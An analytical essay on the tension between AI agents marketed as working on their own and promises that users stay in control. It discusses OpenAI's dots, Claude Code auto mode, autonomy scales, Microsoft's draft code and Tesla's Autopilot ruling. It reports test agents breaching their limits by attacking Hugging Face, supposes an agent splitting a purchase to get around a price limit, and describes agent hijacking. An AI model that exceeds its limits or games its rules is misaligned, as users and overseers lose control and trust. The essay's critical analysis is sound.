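When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, it told customers that the agents "can work on their own" and that "you're always in control". Both promises can be true in some senses of "control", but they seem to conflict when an agent works while its user is asleep and can't make decisions. Developers rarely specify which sense they mean.

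### What developers promised and what they attached

OpenAI has marketed nearly all its agents as able to work independently. In July 2025, it introduced ChatGPT agent as "handling complex tasks from start to finish", such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The company also acknowledged that the agent brought more risks than its earlier models, according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*.

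In April 2026, OpenAI promised that workspace agents would "keep working even when you're not". Its sales page, *AI agents that amplify what you do*, offers agents that "run real workflows on their own". At launch, these agents were a research preview and could ask for approvals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*.

ChatGPT Work followed in July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser used to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Work could stay with a project "for hours if needed".

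Anthropic made a more specific promise about control when it introduced Claude Code in February 2025, describing "an active collaborator" that would keep users "in the loop at every step". By September 2025, it was announcing new features under the title *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its plans have started in auto mode, where Claude takes most steps before the user sees them.

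| Product | What the developer promised | What it attached |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | An agent that will "go off and do it" | Research preview label, confirmation prompts, watch mode |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | "An active collaborator" | Research preview label, approval of every command and file change |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "Complex tasks from start to finish" | Permission before "actions of consequence", takeover and stop controls |
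| Workspace agents, April 2026 | Work that continues while the team is away | Research preview label, approvals by default, administrator controls |
| Muse, September 2026 | An always-on personal agent | Permission settings |
| Dots, September 2026 | Agents "built to handle everything" | Approval of payments and bookings, terms that require oversight |

Dots also differ from OpenAI's earlier agents because they can start work without being asked. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview about the 2025 launch, OpenAI's Isa Fulford said that users still started every task. She wanted agents eventually to do things "without you having to even ask". About 14 months later, OpenAI launched dots, which it says "find ways to help before you ask", for instance by noticing an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better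 deal.

Claims that dots can work independently seem fairly accurate. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how a dot can monitor a project after the user leaves and suggest or complete the next steps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that the journalist Casey Newton tried one that turned down a radio invitation because it clashed with his schedule, answered his bookkeeper's questions, and helped with an insurance form by finding his lease and researching city websites. The test was limited, but the dot did work Newton would otherwise have done himself.

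### What new users expected

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) studied how companies market agents and then watched people try to use them. They searched product directories, a Google Cloud list of business uses and the web, and collected 102 products aimed at people without specialist knowledge. For example, they included Lovable, which builds websites for people who can't program, but left out Cursor, a code editor for software engineers.

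AI agents are advertised for three kinds of use, which often overlap. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, creation means producing things like emails and websites, and insight means analyzing information or recommending a decision. Orchestration raises the most serious questions about control because the agent acts directly, while a bad recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it.

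Shome and colleagues then asked 31 people to try tasks of each kind on Operator and Manus, another agent sold to the general public. Participants described their thoughts as they worked. The tasks were deliberately simple, and participants generally completed them and were impressed. But they ran into five problems:

- The agents' abilities didn't match what participants expected.
- The agents assumed that participants trusted them before giving them reasons to.
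- The agents didn't adapt to different ways of working together.
- The agents produced more messages than participants could comfortably follow.
- The agents were poor at recognizing their own limits.

Several of these problems make it harder for users to stay in control of an agent. A user who can't keep up with an agent's messages can't supervise it well, even with a stop button. A user who misunderstands what an agent can do will also struggle to set sensible limits for it.

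The study shows that people can complete a task with an agent, and like the result, without understanding the agent well. But the study was small, and OpenAI has since replaced Operator. The study also didn't compare people who had read a caveat with people who hadn't, so it can't show whether the caveats improved anyone's expectations.

### Five senses of control

A user could be in control of an agent in at least five senses:

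- **Approving each act:** The agent does nothing important until the user agrees.
- **Watching:** The user sees what the agent is doing and can step in.
- **Setting rules in advance:** The user chooses the agent's goals and decides what it may do alone.
- **Being able to stop:** The user can halt the agent at any time.
- **Being able to undo:** The user can reverse what the agent has done.

Users can approve an agent's actions or watch it work only while they are present. A developer that promises users control over an agent that works overnight must therefore be relying mainly on rules and on the user's ability to stop the agent or undo its work. A user who is asleep may wake too late to do either.

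SiliconANGLE reported that businesses using ChatGPT Work can authorize certain sensitive actions in advance, which saves employees from answering the same confirmation prompt repeatedly. But whoever authorizes an action this way does so before knowing the details of any particular case.

Undoing an agent's action often depends on someone other than the developer. Claude Code saves a copy of the user's files before each edit, so the user can go back to an earlier version. But these copies don't cover changes made by shell commands, and restoring them doesn't take back a message Claude has sent.

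### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale of autonomy based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without involving its user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale for assessing companies' own agents, traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines.

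| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the user only in specified risky situations |
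| 5 | Observer | The agent works with full autonomy, and the user monitors it |

The name "approver" is a little confusing because a user at level 4 approves much less than a user at level 1, where the agent acts only at the user's request or with their approval.

Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2. By their definitions, dots are probably closer to level 4, since they work alone but ask before payments and bookings. Claude Code in auto mode comes close to level 5 for long stretches. Its automated check doesn't lower its level, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the original request. A second AI system that approves actions in the user's place makes the agent more autonomous, even if it also makes it safer.

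Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one run all day without supervision. Morris and colleagues connect the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of autonomy scales, describes theirs as one in which more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible.

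An agent can work alone on a difficult task only if it is capable enough and its developer lets it, so both views can be right. Developers are therefore responsible for how they balance the agent's autonomy with the user's control. If users lost control of OpenAI's agents, for example, the company couldn't explain that just by saying its models had improved.

### The wrong ticket at 2 a.m.

Suppose a user in Chicago has a meeting in Portland, Oregon, in ten days. At 10 p.m. the user asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight to Portland for under $400 and goes to bed. At 2 a.m., five hours before the user wakes up, the agent finds a cheap ticket to Portland, Maine.

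| Kind of control | What happens |
|---|---|
| Approving each act | The agent waits until 7 a.m., when the user may notice the mistake, though the fare may have risen |
| Watching | The user is asleep and sees the purchase only in the morning |
| Setting rules in advance | The ticket meets the price limit, so the agent buys it |
| Being able to stop | The purchase is complete before the user wakes, but the user can stop the agent from booking a hotel in Maine |
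| Being able to undo | The user can probably cancel for a full refund |

Undoing the booking works well here because US consumer protection rules generally require airlines to offer free cancellation for 24 hours, or a free 24-hour hold, when a passenger books directly with the airline at least a week ahead. If the agent had used a travel website, or the flight had been three days away, the user might have lost the money.

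A better rule, such as one that named the airport, could have prevented the mistake. But people tend to write rules against problems they have thought of, and someone who had thought of Maine would have specified Oregon in the request.

No setting lets an agent buy a ticket overnight and also lets the user check the purchase first. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a booking, so a dot should wait until morning, which is sensible but means it can't finish the task on its own. If a business had authorized such purchases in advance, its agent could finish the task but might buy the wrong ticket.

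The right kind of control also depends on the action. Rules and the possibility of a refund may be enough when an agent buys a plane ticket, but sending a confidential email needs approval beforehand because nobody can reliably undo it. The agent could ask for that approval and still do most of its other work alone.

### The argument that the caveats reconciled the two

A defender of the developers could argue as follows:

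1. Being in control of an agent means setting its goals and limits, not making each of its choices.
2. The caveats secured that kind of control.
3. Users understood the caveats.
4. So by selling autonomous agents, developers took away nothing they had promised.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that goals and limits were what developers had promised.

#### Control through goals and limits

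People already exercise this kind of control over other people. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a trip is in charge of it without choosing each connection. Altman made a similar comparison with a chief of staff at the launch of dots. OpenAI also describes control partly as users giving dots goals and defining what the dots may do alone. On this view, having to approve everything would give users less control over their own time.

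A manager can rely on a human assistant's common sense. A good assistant knows which Portland the manager's client is in, or asks. An assistant can also lose their job over a serious mistake, which gives them a reason to be careful. An agent may lack that common sense and has no job to lose, so the user has to state limits that a human assistant would understand without being told.

Dots also weaken the first half of the premise. If a dot looks for ways to help before the user asks, it is choosing some of its own smaller goals. The user may have set a broad goal, such as saving money, but that could lead a dot to look for a cheaper internet plan or to propose canceling a subscription the user enjoys. The user's control then depends more on the limits.

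#### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risk to people. This is a more general reason to doubt that goals and limits are enough. They rank systems by who decides what happens. With a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the model writes and runs new code, and the system is in control.

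They reason that errors build on each other when nobody steps in. A model that misunderstands one fact might choose the wrong tool, then base its next decision on the result. Security problems can also spread, because an attacker who hijacks an agent and steals confidential information can use that information to find more victims. People who trust an unsafe system too much make this worse by giving it more access.

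If they are right, a user who has chosen the goal may still have given up the decisions that matter most. The traveler chose to go to Portland, and the agent made its mistake while working out how to get there.

Mitchell and colleagues support their argument by analyzing marketing, earlier research and examples, but don't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. They accept that some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more. An agent with strict limits and a narrow task could be safer than a less autonomous one whose user approves everything without reading.

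Mitchell and colleagues specifically oppose systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Claude Code writes and runs code, but within limits set by Anthropic and the user. *Defining AI Agents* notes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. So someone could accept Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion and still defend dots.

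That defense depends on the constraints holding, which they did not when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her coauthors had worked on the paper. Those agents weren't consumer products, but the attack shows that a capable agent may not stay within the limits its developer sets.

#### Microsoft's draft rule

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal in September 2026, describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

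The shutdown rule protects the most basic kind of control, but it only helps when someone orders a shutdown. Nobody would have told the agent to stop at 2 a.m., so it would still have bought the ticket to Maine even if it fully accepted shutdown.

The rule about failing tasks is more useful while the user is away. Suppose the agent finds the right airport, but every ticket costs more than $400. An agent that prioritizes finishing might buy the flight in two parts, each under $400. Under Microsoft's rule, it should report in the morning that it couldn't find a ticket. Its developer would have to accept that the product sometimes looks less impressive.

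Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore shows what Microsoft thinks control should require, but it is not evidence that models will comply.

#### Whether the caveats set limits

Some caveats limit what an agent can do, such as ChatGPT Wallet's security check and the rule that users make money transfers themselves. These controls apply even if the user hasn't read a warning. They are the best support for the second premise.

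Labels, warnings and contract terms don't block an agent's actions. Confirmation prompts can, but the evidence on approvals suggests that many users accept dangerous actions.

A permission setting is closer to a real limit, but the user has to understand what it allows. If Matt Robb had misunderstood a setting in Muse, for instance, Meta could argue that Muse stayed within his permissions when it gave a buyer his address. Robb would technically have been in control without knowing it.

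#### Whether users understood them

OpenAI openly addressed control when it launched dots. The same page where it claimed that dots work alone has a section on control, with subheadings about safeguards, permissions and approvals. With ChatGPT Work, OpenAI also encouraged customers to start with "a task you already know well", according to Ars Technica. That is good advice, because someone who knows a budget can spot errors in the agent's analysis of it. Starting this way probably teaches people more about the agent than a general warning would.

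Users may also have learned from news coverage that agents could misbehave. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* pointed out that OpenAI introduced dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

Shome and colleagues found that new users misjudged what agents could do even after trying them. In Yan's experiment, participants felt in control even with the system that protected them least. So a customer may believe the claim "you're always in control" when it isn't true.

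OpenAI's sales language makes this mistake easier to make. The company calls dots "an extension of you", and Wright quoted one of its product developers as comparing a dot with "a second brain", which suggests that users don't need to supervise it. Altman told the audience that a dot "always has your back", according to CBS News, which also encourages people to trust it before it has proved reliable.

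Developers may not need such comparisons to attract customers. Shome and colleagues cite research in which descriptions that emphasized high competence made people less willing to adopt conversational AI. Developers might therefore lose fewer sales than they fear by using more modest language.

### Tesla's names and disclaimers

California has decided a similar dispute about cars. Tesla sold driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", but told buyers that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative law judge's decision that this marketing was misleading and broke state law.

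The disclaimers did not protect Tesla. In its original 2022 accusation, the department had argued that they contradicted the feature names and did not cure the violation. A buyer sees a feature's name first and may never read the text beneath it.

The department was more favorable to a qualification in the name itself. It accepted that "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", Tesla's new name for its more advanced feature, made clear that a driver had to supervise. It gave Tesla time to fix the remaining problem with "Autopilot". In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using that term in its California marketing and would avoid a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars. Tesla sued to overturn the decision.

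The decision rests on rules about advertising vehicles, so it doesn't settle what AI developers may claim. Mistakes with agents also rarely threaten lives the way a distracted driver does. But the decision's reasoning about disclaimers applies to any product with a bold name and a cautious explanation.

OpenAI's marketing of dots is better than Tesla's in one respect, which is that it promises control in a heading rather than in small print. Tesla exaggerated how well its cars could drive themselves but was right that drivers had to supervise. Dots can do a lot of work alone, so OpenAI's claim that the user is always in control is more likely to mislead than its claim that dots can work alone.

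A customer who relied on the headings might not expect OpenAI's terms to make them responsible for oversight. To follow the example of "(Supervised)", OpenAI could put that duty next to the promise by writing, for instance, "Dots can work on their own, and you are responsible for checking what they do."

### What developers had promised

Defenders of the conclusion can point out that neither Altman's 2023 testimony nor the paper by Shavit and colleagues committed OpenAI to having users approve everything an agent does. They can argue that letting an agent take some actions without approval therefore doesn't remove any control users were promised.

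This reply works for 2023, but it doesn't cover what developers promised when they sold agents. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI explained that "you're always in control" meant the agent asked for permission and the user could step in. By September 2026, OpenAI was using the same words for dots, although users controlled them mostly by setting goals and rules, while still approving some actions.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's agents moved from roughly level 2 with Operator to roughly level 4 with dots, where users typically have less say in individual decisions. Many customers probably welcomed the change, but a customer who remembered the earlier explanation could reasonably have expected more say than dots offered.

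Anthropic's case is clearer. Despite the caveats, its original promise that users would be "in the loop at every step" no longer holds for those who start in auto mode. They can return to manual approval, and Anthropic replaced the promise openly, announcing the change and explaining its reasons.

The argument therefore works for a customer who knew from the start that control meant setting goals and limits, and whose agent's limits held. OpenAI and Anthropic had first described control as approving important actions or being able to step in, and the argument fails for customers who understood it that way.

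Feng and colleagues propose making such promises more precise through an "autonomy certificate". An independent body would issue the certificate, which would describe how an agent behaves, including its level of autonomy. A dot asks before buying a ticket but may sort a user's inbox without asking, so its certificate would need to cover different types of action separately. The body would also have to review the certificate whenever the developer changed a default. Customers could then find out before signing up whether a dot asks before it sends an email.
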